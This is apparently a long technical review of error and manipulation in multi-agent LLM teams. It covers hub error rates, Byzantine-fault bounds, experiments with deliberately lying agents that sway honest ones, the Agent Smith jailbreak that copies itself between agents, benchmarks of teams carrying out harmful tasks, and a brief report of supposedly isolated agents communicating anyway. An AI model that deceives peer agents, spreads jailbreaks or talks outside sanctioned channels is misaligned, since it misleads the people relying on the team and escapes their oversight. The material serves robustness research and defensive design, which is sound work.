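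Banu expresses the general limit with the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. A summary can keep or lose information that the full record contains about a result, but it can't add any. The amount lost varies in practice. Patel mentions an experiment in which a single agent repeatedly rewrote its own notes. At one point the notes shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122, and the agent then did worse than it had without the notes.

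A team can have evidence of an error in its record and still not use it. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator directs specialized agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that 90% of the system's failed runs contained evidence against the error that no agent acted on. This figure doesn't show whether the orchestrator ignored the evidence, left it out of a summary or never received it. To test this directly, researchers could put a warning in one agent's report, check whether the orchestrator's summary includes it, and compare the final result with that of a team whose members read the report themselves.

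A better model at the hub can't make up for evidence it never receives. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with faulty messages, switching to another model fixed between 0.2% and 4.5% of failed runs, while adding a second route for evidence to reach the deciding agent fixed 19% to 27%.

### When a hub lowers risk and when it concentrates it

A hub reduces the share of runs with an error only if it makes fewer mistakes than it removes. With the same symbols as before, the condition is:

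*h* < 1 − [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))]<sup>*n*</sup>

The table applies it to teams of five.

| Workers' error rate | Share of errors the hub catches | Runs with an error, no hub | Runs with an error, hub errs in 10% of runs | Hub helps if it errs in fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 41% | 19% | 35% of runs |
| 10% | 40% | 41% | 34% | 20% of runs |
| 10% | 0% | 41% | 47% | never helps |
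| 2% | 80% | 10% | 12% | 8% of runs |

A hub that only joins the workers' outputs can only add errors. In the last row, the hub is as good as the one in the first row, but the workers are so accurate that it makes more mistakes than it catches. So as workers improve, the hub must improve too to remain useful as a checker. Even if it doesn't, the team may still need it to divide up the work.

These figures count a run with one wrong part the same as a run with five. That suits a computer program that fails if any part is broken, but not a set of five separate reports, where four good ones are still useful. If a mistake by the hub spoils all five parts, as a wrong instruction to every worker might, the hub from the first row produces five wrong parts in the 10% of runs in which it errs and an average of 0.1 in the others. The overall average is 0.59 wrong parts per run, up from 0.5 without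 a hub, even though the hub cuts the share of runs with an error from 41% to 19%. The hub also raises the chance that all five parts are wrong from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

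## Dishonest agents and manipulation passed between agents

A dishonest hub or worker, unlike a faulty one, chooses its errors. If B, one of the five managers, misreads the ledger, B reports 370 units instead of 310 to everyone and withdraws the figure when a colleague points to the right page. A dishonest B can report 370 to A and 290 to C, keeping both figures close to last month's so that they look plausible.

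Telling different members different things is especially damaging because honest members who apply the same voting rule to different inputs can reach different results. Computer scientists call a member that may behave in any of these ways "Byzantine", after a story about generals, some of them traitors, who can communicate only by messenger.

### Why three members cannot cope with one liar

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) sets two requirements for a group in which one member reports a value to the rest. All honest receivers must settle on the same value, and if the sender is honest, that value must be the one it sent. Messages are unsigned, so no member can prove what another member told it.

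Suppose that in a group of three agents, B sends a figure to A and C. A hears 310 from B, but C tells A that B's figure was 370. Either C is lying about an honest report, or B gave the two of them different figures. A sees the same two messages in both cases. If A and C both believe the sender, A is right when C is the liar. But when B is the liar, A keeps 310 and C keeps 370, so the two honest agents disagree. If they believe the relayed figure instead, A gets the wrong figure when C is the liar.

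A fourth member, D, solves the problem. A, C and D tell each other what B told them, and each takes the majority of the three figures. If C is the liar, A still has 310 from both B and D. If B is the liar, the other three are honest, so they have the same three figures and reach the same result. If all three figures differ, they use a default agreed in advance.

A group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* liars. If 3*f* members were enough, three members could each simulate *f* of them and so tolerate one liar, which is impossible. A group of five can therefore tolerate only one liar, since tolerating two takes seven members. The bound already allows for liars who work together, and requiring only approximate agreement doesn't lower it.

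The method needs many messages. Among five members, each report takes four direct messages and 12 relayed ones, so all five reports take 80. If the managers trusted each other, they could pool their figures with only eight messages. Seven members guarding against two liars need another round of relaying and 1,092 messages in total.

### Why two routes are not enough

The method also assumes that everyone is linked to everyone. Dolev (1981), in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment*, removed that assumption and showed that agreement is possible only if the liars make up less than a third of the members and number less than half of the network's connectivity. *The Byzantine generals strike again* (1982) states the same result. Connectivity is the smallest number of members whose removal would split the network. At least that many routes connect any two members without sharing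 anyone in between. Tolerating *f* liars takes 2*f* + 1 such routes, because each liar can corrupt only one of them, which leaves at least *f* + 1 true copies of a message against at most *f* false ones.

When one member of a team may be lying, two separate routes between a sender and a receiver can expose a contradiction, but resolving it takes a third. In the ring, A can reach C through B, or through E and D. If B changes A's figure on the way, C receives two versions and cannot tell which is right. The ring groups in the marble experiment could settle such a conflict by asking, because everyone answered honestly.

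| Network of five | Links | Separate routes between any two members | Can always agree despite one liar, unsigned messages | Can always agree despite one liar, signed messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10 | 4 | yes | yes |
| Hub, with the other four in a ring | 8 | 3 | yes | yes |
| Ring | 5 | 2 | no | yes |
| Star | 4 | 1 | no | only if the hub is honest |
| Chain | 4 | 1 | no | only if the liar is at an end |

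The complete network of five people has ten links, two more than it needs to provide three separate routes between members. Each member must have at least three neighbours, which takes at least eight links, and a hub with a ring around it has exactly eight.

A "no" in the table means that whatever procedure the group uses, some liar could defeat it, though many liars would still fail. The results assume two-way links, and the two conditions are not sufficient for networks with one-way links, such as most LLM pipelines.

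### What signatures change

Nobody can forge a signature in this theory, and any change to a signed message is detectable. C can no longer claim that B reported 370 without showing B's signature on that number. If B signs two different figures, the others can compare them and identify B as the liar.

Lamport and colleagues proved that a group using signed messages can tolerate any number of liars, as long as the honest members can reach each other without going through a liar. A ring of five that loses one member becomes a chain, so the other four can still communicate, but the members of a star cannot communicate without the hub. A dishonest hub is therefore even worse than a careless one.

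Signatures don't help if B signs the same false figure for everyone. Only B has seen the ledger, so the group will agree on 370. Lamport and colleagues make this point about computers that read a faulty sensor. An agreement procedure can ensure that they all use the same reading, but only other sensors can reveal that the reading is wrong.

### Honest agents can be persuaded

The theorems assume that an honest member follows the procedure whatever the liars say. An LLM agent may instead come to believe the liars' arguments and repeat the falsehood in good faith. Seven agents are just enough to tolerate two liars. If the liars persuade one honest agent, the team has three sources of false messages, and tolerating three liars would take ten agents. Lamport and colleagues also note that majority voting relies on honest processors giving the same output for the same input. Copies of a language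 model often give different outputs.

The bounds are too strict for LLM teams in another respect, because they concern values that a receiver cannot check. If one agent writes a program that passes a reliable test, the other agents can accept the program on that evidence, even if most of the team is lying. How much a liar can achieve therefore depends on the task and on how easily the model gives in, as well as on the network.

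### Agreeing on a number

LLM teams often fail to agree even when every member is honest. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents in a complete network each started with a number from 0 to 50 and had 50 rounds to settle on one of their starting numbers. They had no reason to prefer any particular number. Without dishonest agents, 41.6% of runs succeeded. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. Just mentioning to the larger model that some agents might be dishonest lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

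Adding one to four liars to eight honest agents made agreement even rarer. Most failed runs ran out of time, and few stopped on an invalid result. The stopping rule probably contributed to this, because a run ended early only if two-thirds of all the agents, including the liars, voted to stop. If there were four liars and none voted to stop, all eight honest agents had to, so any one of them could block the decision. Berdoz and colleagues required each liar to send everyone the same message, so the experiment didn't test liars who send different messages to different agents, which is what makes the classical problem hard.

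*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) reports a similar test with 15 honest agents based on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, and liars who worked together to stop them from agreeing. The classical bound allows up to seven liars here, because 15 + 7 = 3 × 7 + 1. But in one set of runs, with ten per condition, the honest agents agreed 70% of the time with no liars, 10% with two and 30% with four.

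A filter from the classical literature brought agreement to 100% with both two and four liars. Before an agent reads its colleagues' numbers, ordinary code sorts them and removes the *f* highest and the *f* lowest. If there are no more than *f* liars, any false number that survives must lie within the range of the honest ones. The filter also worked when the researchers set *f* to 6 but included fewer liars:

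| Number of liars | Runs with agreement, no filter | Runs with agreement, filter set for six liars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The first row suggests that part of the filter's benefit is unrelated to dishonesty. The filter narrows the range of numbers each agent sees, which helps honest agents converge. In a second, densely connected network, the agents mostly agreed without the filter when there were four or fewer liars, and adding it helped little.

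Anand and Pappas note that their liars favoured extreme numbers, which this filter is designed to remove, and that a subtler liar might get past it. The filter would also be hard to apply to ordinary work, because written plans have no highest or lowest value to cut. Neither task had a single right answer, so neither experiment shows whether a team can agree on the truth when a member argues for something false.

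### How far one liar's answers spread

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *NetSafe* with six GPT-4o-mini agents. One agent, the liar, defended a wrong answer for ten rounds, while the other five read their neighbours' answers and reasons and could revise their own answers. The table gives the five honest agents' accuracy after the last round, on 153 factual statements and 113 mathematics problems. The liar's centrality is its entry in the network's principal eigenvector, the quantity that sets a claim's early growth in Xie and colleagues' model.

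| Network of six | Separate routes | Liar's centrality | Facts, no liar | Facts, one liar | Facts, two liars | Mathematics, no liar | Mathematics, one liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, liar at the end | 1 | 0.23 | 93.7% | 84.2% | 81.4% | 87.6% | 83.7% |
| Complete | 5 | 0.41 | 93.5% | 80.4% | 58.5% | 89.4% | 85.8% |
| Ring | 2 | 0.41 | 91.8% | 78.2% | 71.7% | 88.8% | 83.9% |
| Tree, liar at the top | 1 | 0.51 | 92.6% | 75.0% | 63.4% | 87.6% | 83.0% |
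| "Star", liar at the hub | 3 | 0.54 | 92.9% | 66.8% | 57.0% | 89.4% | 84.8% |

The "star" is almost certainly a hub with a ring around it. The paper gives its efficiency, a measure based on the distances between members, as 0.833. A hub whose five outer members also form a ring has that efficiency, while a plain star of six would have 0.667. The network therefore has three separate routes between any two members, enough to guarantee agreement despite one liar if the agents followed the classical procedure. Yet it did worst on the factual statements, and the chain, which offers no such guarantee, did best. The agents were weighing arguments rather than following such a procedure, and the extra routes gave the liar's arguments more ways to reach them.

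In *NetSafe*'s tests with one liar, accuracy was lower wherever the liar's centrality was higher, on both the factual statements and a set of commonsense questions. The paper reports this as a correlation of −0.90 and treats the negative sign as a failure of the measure, but a negative correlation would be expected if a well-placed liar does more harm. *NetSafe* concludes that highly connected networks are more vulnerable, but the liar's centrality predicts the order of the networks much better than the number of links does. The complete network has the most links, yet it had the second-highest accuracy on the factual statements.

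Centrality can't be the whole explanation. In another test, on the commonsense questions, Yu, Wang and colleagues moved the liar from the hub of the "star" to an outer position, where its centrality is just 0.38. Accuracy rose only from 53.5% to 55.5%, still well below the ring's 61.4%.

On mathematics, one liar lowered every network's score by 3.5 to 4.9 points, so the choice of network hardly mattered. The agents could work through a calculation themselves, which may have helped them resist a false argument. With a second liar, this resistance weakened in every network except the chain, which still scored 82.7%, while the complete network fell to 73.5%.

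The choice of model affected accuracy more than the choice of network. When agents based on the older Claude 3 Haiku judged the factual statements with one liar present, their accuracy fell from 78.0% to 28.6% in the chain and from 76.2% to 9.4% in the "star". These were again the best and worst networks, but they differed by 19 points, while the two models differed by 56 points in the chain.

The paper also overstates how well teams resist prejudice. GPT-4o-mini agents rejected almost every stereotype that a lying agent defended, and the paper describes teams as nearly impervious to this kind of manipulation. But with Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy fell from about 96% to about 70% in both the chain and the complete network. GPT-4o-mini's resistance seems to have come more from its training than from the team.

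### Who judges how reliable a message is

A team can give more weight to messages that are likely to be right, but the source of those weights matters. In one recent method for LLM teams, each agent states its own confidence. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested this method on teams of four strong agents, two weaker honest ones and one liar that always claimed complete confidence. They compared it with their own method, in which each receiver scores the answers it reads, discards up to three that score lower than its own, and then revises its answer.

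The table shows the strong agents' accuracy before and after they communicated. These agents ran on GPT-4o-mini for the 100 mathematics problems and GPT-5 for the 30 commonsense questions.

| Network of seven | Mathematics, sender states confidence | Mathematics, receiver scores | Common sense, sender states confidence | Common sense, receiver scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built for robustness | 79% → 48% | 77% → 80% | 83% → 39% | 83% → 78% |
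| Complete | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| Random | 80% → 41% | 81% → 77% | 83% → 23% | 84% → 78% |

With stated confidence, the strong agents lost more than 30 points on mathematics and more than 40 on common sense in every network. The weaker agents' mistakes may have contributed to these losses, but the experiment had no condition without them to check this. Using the receivers' scores instead prevented most of the losses but rarely made the strong agents better than they were alone. The paper's claim that the method consistently improves performance is therefore too strong.

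Lee and colleagues argue that a liar can't manipulate a score that the receiver computes. A liar can't set the score directly, but the receiver bases it on the text of the answer, so a persuasive wrong answer could still score well. Their proof guarantees only that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring reliable answer. The method also adds a separate scoring step to every round, so seven agents make 49 model calls in three rounds, compared with 28 in an ordinary debate.

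Other fault-tolerant designs have a leader propose an answer for the team to accept or reject. Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, points out that if several leaders in a row are dishonest, the team must start again after each one, which is slow when every attempt needs new model calls. In Jo's alternative, several workers answer at once and separate evaluators rank their answers. According to Lee and colleagues, this design requires links between all the workers and all the evaluators, and works poorly when the evaluators' scores vary widely.

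### Harmful requests and manipulation that copies itself

A false answer can only mislead the agent that reads it, but some manipulation also makes that agent pass it on. The best-known early demonstration is *Agent Smith*, a 2024 paper whose title claims that a single image can jailbreak a million agents, which means getting them to ignore their safety rules. Niu and colleagues describe the manipulation as spreading between agents that met in random pairs. If every affected agent met an unaffected one in each round and always passed the manipulation on, the number affected would double each round and exceed a million after 20 rounds. Actual spread would be slower because affected agents would increasingly meet each other, and it would die out below the same kind of threshold that applies to false claims.

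*Agent Smith* showed that such spread was possible with the models of its time, but its agents met at random, so the result is weak evidence about small teams with fixed links. In *NetSafe*, ordinary harmful content hardly spread. Five of the six agents in one complete network produced it for ten rounds, and their toxicity scores averaged 0.92, while the only honest agent's score stayed at about 0.10. This doesn't contradict *Agent Smith*, because the content in *NetSafe* was not designed to copy itself.

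The manipulation can also come from a user who gives the whole team a harmful task. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) measured how often teams carried out such tasks, and the safest network depended on the benchmark. On OS-Harm, a single agent carried out 4.5% of the harmful tasks, the star 9.1%, the complete network 13.6% and the chain 15.9%. On BrowserART, the complete network had the lowest rate, below the single agent's 10%. The paper attributes the complete network's good results to planning agents that could see the whole task and refuse it. On RedCode-Gen, the chain rarely refused at the planning stage and carried out 42.5% of the harmful tasks.

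These comparisons also assume that messages travel only over the links the designer intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating.

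## Whole LLM teams compared on realistic tasks

Experiments that plant errors or assign agents to lie isolate one mechanism at a time. In ordinary work, agents make their own mistakes, and several mechanisms help or hurt the team at once. Kim and colleagues ran the largest comparison of whole teams, testing a single agent against independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid teams in 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task.

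### The tasks and the computing budget

Kim and colleagues took their tasks from six benchmarks. Finance-Agent has 50 questions for an entry-level financial analyst. BrowseComp-Plus tasks involve finding facts scattered over several websites, PlanCraft tasks involve planning the steps to make an item in the game Minecraft, and Workbench tasks are office jobs such as managing email and calendars. They used 100 tasks from each of these three, and later added 20 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified and 20 command-line jobs from Terminal-Bench. Most of the models date from 2025, and the strongest include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The teams had three workers, plus an orchestrator in the centralized version.

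The paper reports that all arrangements had the same budget of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per task on average, but the budgets do not appear to have been closely matched. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while a centralized team of three workers under an orchestrator could take up to 45, with three steps per worker in each of up to five rounds. The centralized team averaged 27.7 turns per task and the single agent 7.2. The two had almost the same overall success rate, but the single agent achieved about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so the centralized team must have used about three times as many tokens.

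A team has clearly done worse if it loses to a single agent despite taking more turns, but if it wins, the reason may be the extra work rather than the communication.

### Results by task

The table gives the average success rate across models, with the relative change from the single agent in brackets. The last two rows are averages of the scores that Kim and colleagues list for nine models.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
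|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 54.8% (+57%) | 63.1% (+81%) | 60.9% (+75%) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 20.7% (−35%) | 31.9% (0%) | 34.7% (+9%) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% (−70%) | 28.2% (−50%) | 33.2% (−41%) |
| Office jobs | 62.9% | 56.0% (−11%) | 62.1% (−1%) | 66.4% (+6%) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 44.4% (−15%) | 50.6% (−3%) | 49.4% (−5%) |
| Command-line jobs | 34.4% | 35.0% (+2%) | 27.8% (−19%) | 32.2% (−6%) |

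Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast between finance and planning to whether the work can be split up. One agent can look at a company's revenue while another looks at its costs, and neither needs the other's result until the end. In Minecraft, every crafting step uses up materials, which changes what can be crafted next. Three agents planning different steps soon have different ideas of what is in the inventory.

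Averaged over all tasks and teams, the relative change was −0.3%. An earlier version of the paper, with only the first four benchmarks, reported −3.5%, but the minus sign was probably a mistake. The 95% confidence interval printed beside that figure runs from −18.6% to +25.7%, which is centred on about +3.5%, and the results for the separate tasks also average roughly +3.5%. An average near zero is of little use to a designer when it combines a gain of 81% with a loss of 70%.

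The table also shows that, for these tasks, using a team at all mattered much more than who in the team could message whom. In finance, the centralized team scored 28 points higher than the single agent, but the independent team, whose members exchanged no messages, also scored 20 points higher. The centralized and decentralized teams differed by at most about five points on any task. The hybrid team's results were similar, with 60.4% in finance and 34.6% in planning.

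The psychologist Shaw also found in the 1960s that the best network depends on the task, with the star suiting simple tasks and the complete network suiting complex ones. But the human experiments compared networks only with each other, because nobody could solve the puzzle alone. An LLM agent may be able to solve its task alone, so a single agent is often the strongest alternative to any network. In Kim and colleagues' results, whether a team outperforms a single agent varies more with the task than the ranking of the networks does, but the ranking varies too. The centralized team did better than the decentralized one in finance and software repair and worse on the other four tasks, though the software gap was about one point on 20 tasks.

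### What the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 measure

This study's best-known numbers are its error amplification factors, which were 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized. Kim and colleagues described error amplification on Google's research blog as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, and credited the orchestrator with catching errors before they spread. VentureBeat's *Research shows more agents isn't a reliable path to better enterprise AI* repeated that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent. Most readers would take that figure to mean 17 times as many wrong results.

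That cannot be right. On the first four benchmarks the single agent failed 53.4% of tasks, so a team that failed every task would have an error rate only 1.9 times as high. The actual ratios are easy to work out from the success rates:

| Failure rate divided by the single agent's | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Web research | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
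| Planning in Minecraft | 1.92 | 1.66 | 1.55 |
| Office jobs | 1.19 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Software repair | 1.16 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| Command-line jobs | 0.99 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| All six, weighted equally | 1.14 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| Published amplification factor | 17.2 | 4.4 | 7.8 |

The independent teams had the highest failure rate overall, but by 14%, not 1,600%. The published factors also imply that the centralized team did much better than the decentralized one, but the decentralized team actually failed slightly less often.

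The earlier version of the paper defined amplification as the ratio in the table. The revised version keeps the same five values but presents them as trace-level amplification, estimated from the tokens in the agents' records. It gives no formula or worked example for that estimate in the section on error dynamics or the appendices, so readers can't check from the paper how the value of 17.2 was obtained or what it means.

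The paper does describe an analysis that sorts tokens into those found in only one agent's reasoning, those shared by several agents, and those that contradict another agent. Successful runs contained less contradictory text, a median of 2.3% compared with 8.1% in failed runs. Less contradiction is a plausible sign of good coordination, but the factor of 17.2 doesn't follow from it.

Other measures in the same section show much smaller differences. Factual errors were 22.7% less common on average in teams that communicated than in single agents, and 4.6% more common in independent teams. Kim and colleagues also found that agents left out a previously established fact in 15.8% to 25.2% of single-agent runs, 24.1% of independent runs and 8.3% of centralized runs. Agents misread messages or came into conflict over who should do what in 12.4% of hybrid runs, compared with 1.8% of centralized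 runs. So an orchestrator probably helps a team keep track of facts and avoid some mistakes. But that benefit is much smaller than a comparison of 17.2 with 4.4 suggests, and it didn't give the centralized team a higher overall success rate than the single agent.

The factor also did poorly as a predictor in Kim and colleagues' regression, an equation that estimates success from features of the model, task and team. In the revised version, trace-level amplification had no detectable effect of its own (*p* = 0.658). In the earlier version, amplification appeared to do more harm on tasks with many tools (*p* = 0.007), but this effect was no longer detectable once the study grew to six benchmarks (*p* = 0.332). The one effect that remained was that amplification appeared to do more harm where the single agent was already good (*p* = 0.022).

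Even that result is hard to interpret. The regression uses a single amplification value for each arrangement, such as 17.2 for every independent team, whatever the model or task. With only five distinct values, it can't separate the effect of amplification from that of anything else that differs between the arrangements, such as the number of turns.

The independent team was also unusually weak for its type, because it had no vote or other check at the end. Kim and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against combining agents' work without checking it, not against having agents work separately.

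### When one agent is already good enough

Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to help on tasks where a single agent succeeded less than about 45% of the time, and to make little difference or do harm above that level. This finding, which concerns single-agent performance rather than networks, held up best under their own statistical checks. It remained significant (*p* = 0.004) after they allowed for the fact that results from the same benchmark are not independent, while most of the other effects in the regression did not.

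As further support, the paper reports that the rule held for 94% of 16 model-benchmark pairs, which covered software repair and command-line tasks. Comparing the single agent with the best of the four teams in the published scores gives the same figure, 15 out of 16. The best team beat the single agent in all nine pairs where the single agent scored below 45%, and lost to it in six of the other seven.

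The nine wins are weaker evidence than they seem. If all five arrangements were equally good, the best of the four teams would beat the single agent about four times in five, and nine wins out of nine would happen about 13% of the time. The six losses are much stronger evidence, because the teams had four chances to win each time. Luck may still explain some of the pattern, because with only 20 tasks, a single agent that gets lucky is more likely both to score above 45% and to look better than the teams.

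Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a simple model that would produce such a limit. Suppose that in each round of communication, an agent with a wrong answer becomes right with probability *a*, and an agent with a right answer becomes wrong with probability *b*. If a share *p* of agents are right, the expected change in one round is:

(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*

The change in accuracy is positive when *p* is below *a*/(*a* + *b*) and negative above it. If communication corrects 20% of wrong answers (*a* = 0.2) and spoils 10% of right ones (*b* = 0.1), the threshold is 67%. A group that starts at 50% accuracy gains five points in the first round, and one that starts at 80% loses four. Good agents have more right answers to lose, so communication can hurt them even when it is more likely to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one.

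The model makes the strong simplifying assumption that *a* and *b* stay the same however many colleagues are right. It also implies that the limit depends on how well agents recognize good arguments, so the limit need not be 45% for every LLM and task. A team that could check its answers with a reliable test would have a much higher limit.

### Newer models and mixed teams

Kim and colleagues tested their equation on three models that they had not used to fit it, giving each 100 web research tasks:

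| Model | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 40% | 44% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 36% | 48% | 40% | 40% |

A centralized or decentralized team did best with all three models, though with GPT-5.2 it beat the single agent by only three tasks. Independent teams' poor record does not hold for every model, since they did worse than a single agent when using GPT-5.2 but slightly better when using either Gemini model.

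For all three models, the equation wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would do best. It predicted a success rate of 56%, but the hybrid teams reached 39% to 44%. The paper's widely repeated claim that the equation finds the best arrangement in 87% of new cases applies to held-out combinations from the original experiments. The results from these three models show that the equation can't be relied on for stronger models.

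The blog post concludes that smarter models increase the need for teams. The 45% limit is evidence of the opposite for any fixed task, since a better model raises the single agent's score and leaves less for a team to add. Both could be true if people give better models harder work. Even so, a team that helped on a task in 2025 may well waste money on the same task with a later model.

Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models within a team. In all three model families, a centralized team did better with a weak orchestrator and strong workers than with the reverse, scoring 21% against 19% with OpenAI's models, 42% against 37% with Anthropic's and 23% against 18% with Google's. This conflicts with the GAIA tests, where the orchestrator's ability mattered more than the workers'. The differences are small given only 100 tasks, and the orchestrators in the two studies had different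 jobs, so it is still unclear which role most needs the better model.

### Comparing teams with equal amounts of computing

Much of the research that favours teams compares several agents, making many calls, with one agent that answers once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected nine studies to examine what happens when the single agent gets a fairer chance, for example by answering several times and taking the most common answer. Repeated answering of this kind is the same as an independent team that votes, which Kim and colleagues did not include in their comparison.

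Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than these stronger baselines. Their average was lower in eight of the studies and higher in one. Teams had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they did not beat the stronger baseline.

The cost of reading messages makes the difference in budget larger than it looks. Suppose *n* agents debate for *T* rounds, each reads the others' latest answers, and the answer makes up a share *r* of the tokens in an ordinary call. The debate then costs as many tokens as this number of separate answers:

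*nT* + (*T* − 1)*n*(*n* − 1)*r*

For five agents, three rounds and *r* of one-half, that is 15 + 20, or 35 answers, so the debate uses seven times the tokens of a vote among five. If the vote still wins, as it often does, the difference in tokens doesn't undermine the conclusion. If the debate wins, the experimenter should compare it with a vote among 35 before crediting the discussion.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classifies Kim and colleagues' budgets as only approximately matched. This does not undermine their planning result, because the teams did more work and still lost. The teams' gain in finance is less clear, because a single agent allowed as many steps as the team might have closed some of the gap, and the experiment did not include one.

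*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares single agents with teams given the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require linking several facts. The single agents matched or beat the teams. Tran and Kiela argue that passing messages can only lose information compared with one agent that has everything in its context and uses it perfectly. Teams should therefore become competitive when a single agent uses its context badly or when the team can use more compute. They also found that AI companies' controls for limiting a model's thinking, particularly for Gemini 2.5, can be inaccurate enough to make teams look better than they are.

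This argument doesn't apply when members start with different facts, as in Leavitt's puzzle. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this case with an open-weight model, dividing the evidence for multiple-choice questions among the agents. Debate did better than a vote that used fewer tokens, but worse than a control in which the messages had the wrong content, and worse than guessing among the four options. Even when agents need each other's facts, therefore, communication works only if they mention the facts that only they know and use the ones they receive.

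### Why teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked through the records of seven existing systems for causes of failure, which success rates don't show. Experts read 150 records closely and developed a list of 14 kinds of failure. An LLM then used the list to label more than 1,600 records. According to the summary *multi agent systems fail like organizations*, the LLM's labels agreed with human labels 94% of the time.

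The 14 kinds fall into three groups. Design failures include agents ignoring the task or their role. Failures between agents include lost or misunderstood information. In verification failures, the team stops too early or checks its result badly. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches the groups to three places where a designer can add a check: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the test for whether the job is finished.

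An April 2025 version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* attributes 42% of failures to design problems, 37% to problems between agents, and 21% to verification. The largest group is therefore not mainly about messages, since an agent with a bad role description will fail in a ring as well as in a star. Huang and colleagues' Challenger supports this view, because it recovered most of a chain's lost performance by changing the agents' roles.

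*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) notes that clearer role definitions and changes to the orchestration did not solve the problem either in Cemri and colleagues' experiments. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their conclusion that better models would not be enough and that teams also need good organization. But the systems they studied used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so this conclusion is only a prediction about later models.

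The taxonomy is of little help in judging which network is safer. Liu and colleagues point out that most methods for diagnosing failures, including this one, use the record of a run and do not take the network into account. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a newer taxonomy, analyzes only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. If agents also ignored each other in half of their successful discussions, for example, the same behavior in a failed discussion would explain very little about the failure.

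*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared several arrangements of agents on forecasting questions and linked three failures to particular arrangements. In one case, agents that criticized each other's forecasts talked a correct minority out of its view. In another, a pipeline produced a confident forecast because no later agent checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. In a third, agents that had to reach a consensus settled near the midpoint of their estimates. Conformity, one-way links and averaging would be expected to cause these failures, but three cases can't show how often each occurs.

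Some teams fail because an agent's output is in the wrong format, rather than because of poor reasoning or communication. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, one of the hierarchical systems in Huang and colleagues' experiments, running on a small Qwen model. Formatting errors kept the team from producing an answer in 57% of its failures on a set of mathematics problems and 22% of its failures on a set of graduate-level science questions. A designer who saw only the success rates might blame the hierarchy and rearrange the links, when the program needed to read the agents' output more flexibly or request it again.

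## Designing a network to contain faults and manipulation

A better output parser fixes formatting errors. A designer can address the other failures by changing who sends messages to whom, when agents start talking, and what happens to messages in transit. Each of these changes has a drawback, and a few of them counteract each other.

### Six choices and what they cost

The easiest precaution is to collect an answer from every agent before any of them reads another's. In Choi and colleagues' tests, a vote among separate answers beat a debate on average. The program should store and count these first answers, because telling an agent to answer before it reads another agent's draft did not protect the models Gong and colleagues tested. This step takes one call per agent, and it achieves little if each agent has only part of the evidence.

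An important claim should reach the deciding agent by two routes that share no relay. In Zhou and colleagues' chain, where the second copy was always uncorrupted, one extra link rescued about half of the runs. Often the simplest second route is to give the deciding agent the source document as well as the summary. A second route also gives the agent more to read and creates another way for a false claim to reach it.

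Agents need two-way channels wherever a receiver may have to ask what a message means. Letting agents challenge messages recovered most of the performance that one of Huang and colleagues' chains had lost to a faulty coder. *AgentAsk* used a separate model to ask questions, which improved results modestly with little overhead. Where a message needs no interpretation, a one-way link has less overhead and prevents the receiver from talking the sender out of a right answer.

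Designers can also cap how many agents receive a claim before anybody checks it. The best evidence for this comes from Yu and colleagues, who found that an error did far more damage in material every agent read than in one agent's input. A shared file therefore needs more checking than a private message. Cutting links won't help if agents then send more messages over the remaining ones, because the threshold in Niu and colleagues' model depends on total exposure. A cap also slows correct answers, which spread along the same links.

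A checker is most useful if it has different information from the workers or runs on a different model. A compiler is an extreme case, since it shares none of a language model's blind spots. Two models from different companies may still share many errors, so a designer should measure how often their actual mistakes overlap. The checker also has to make fewer mistakes than it removes, which gets harder as the workers improve.

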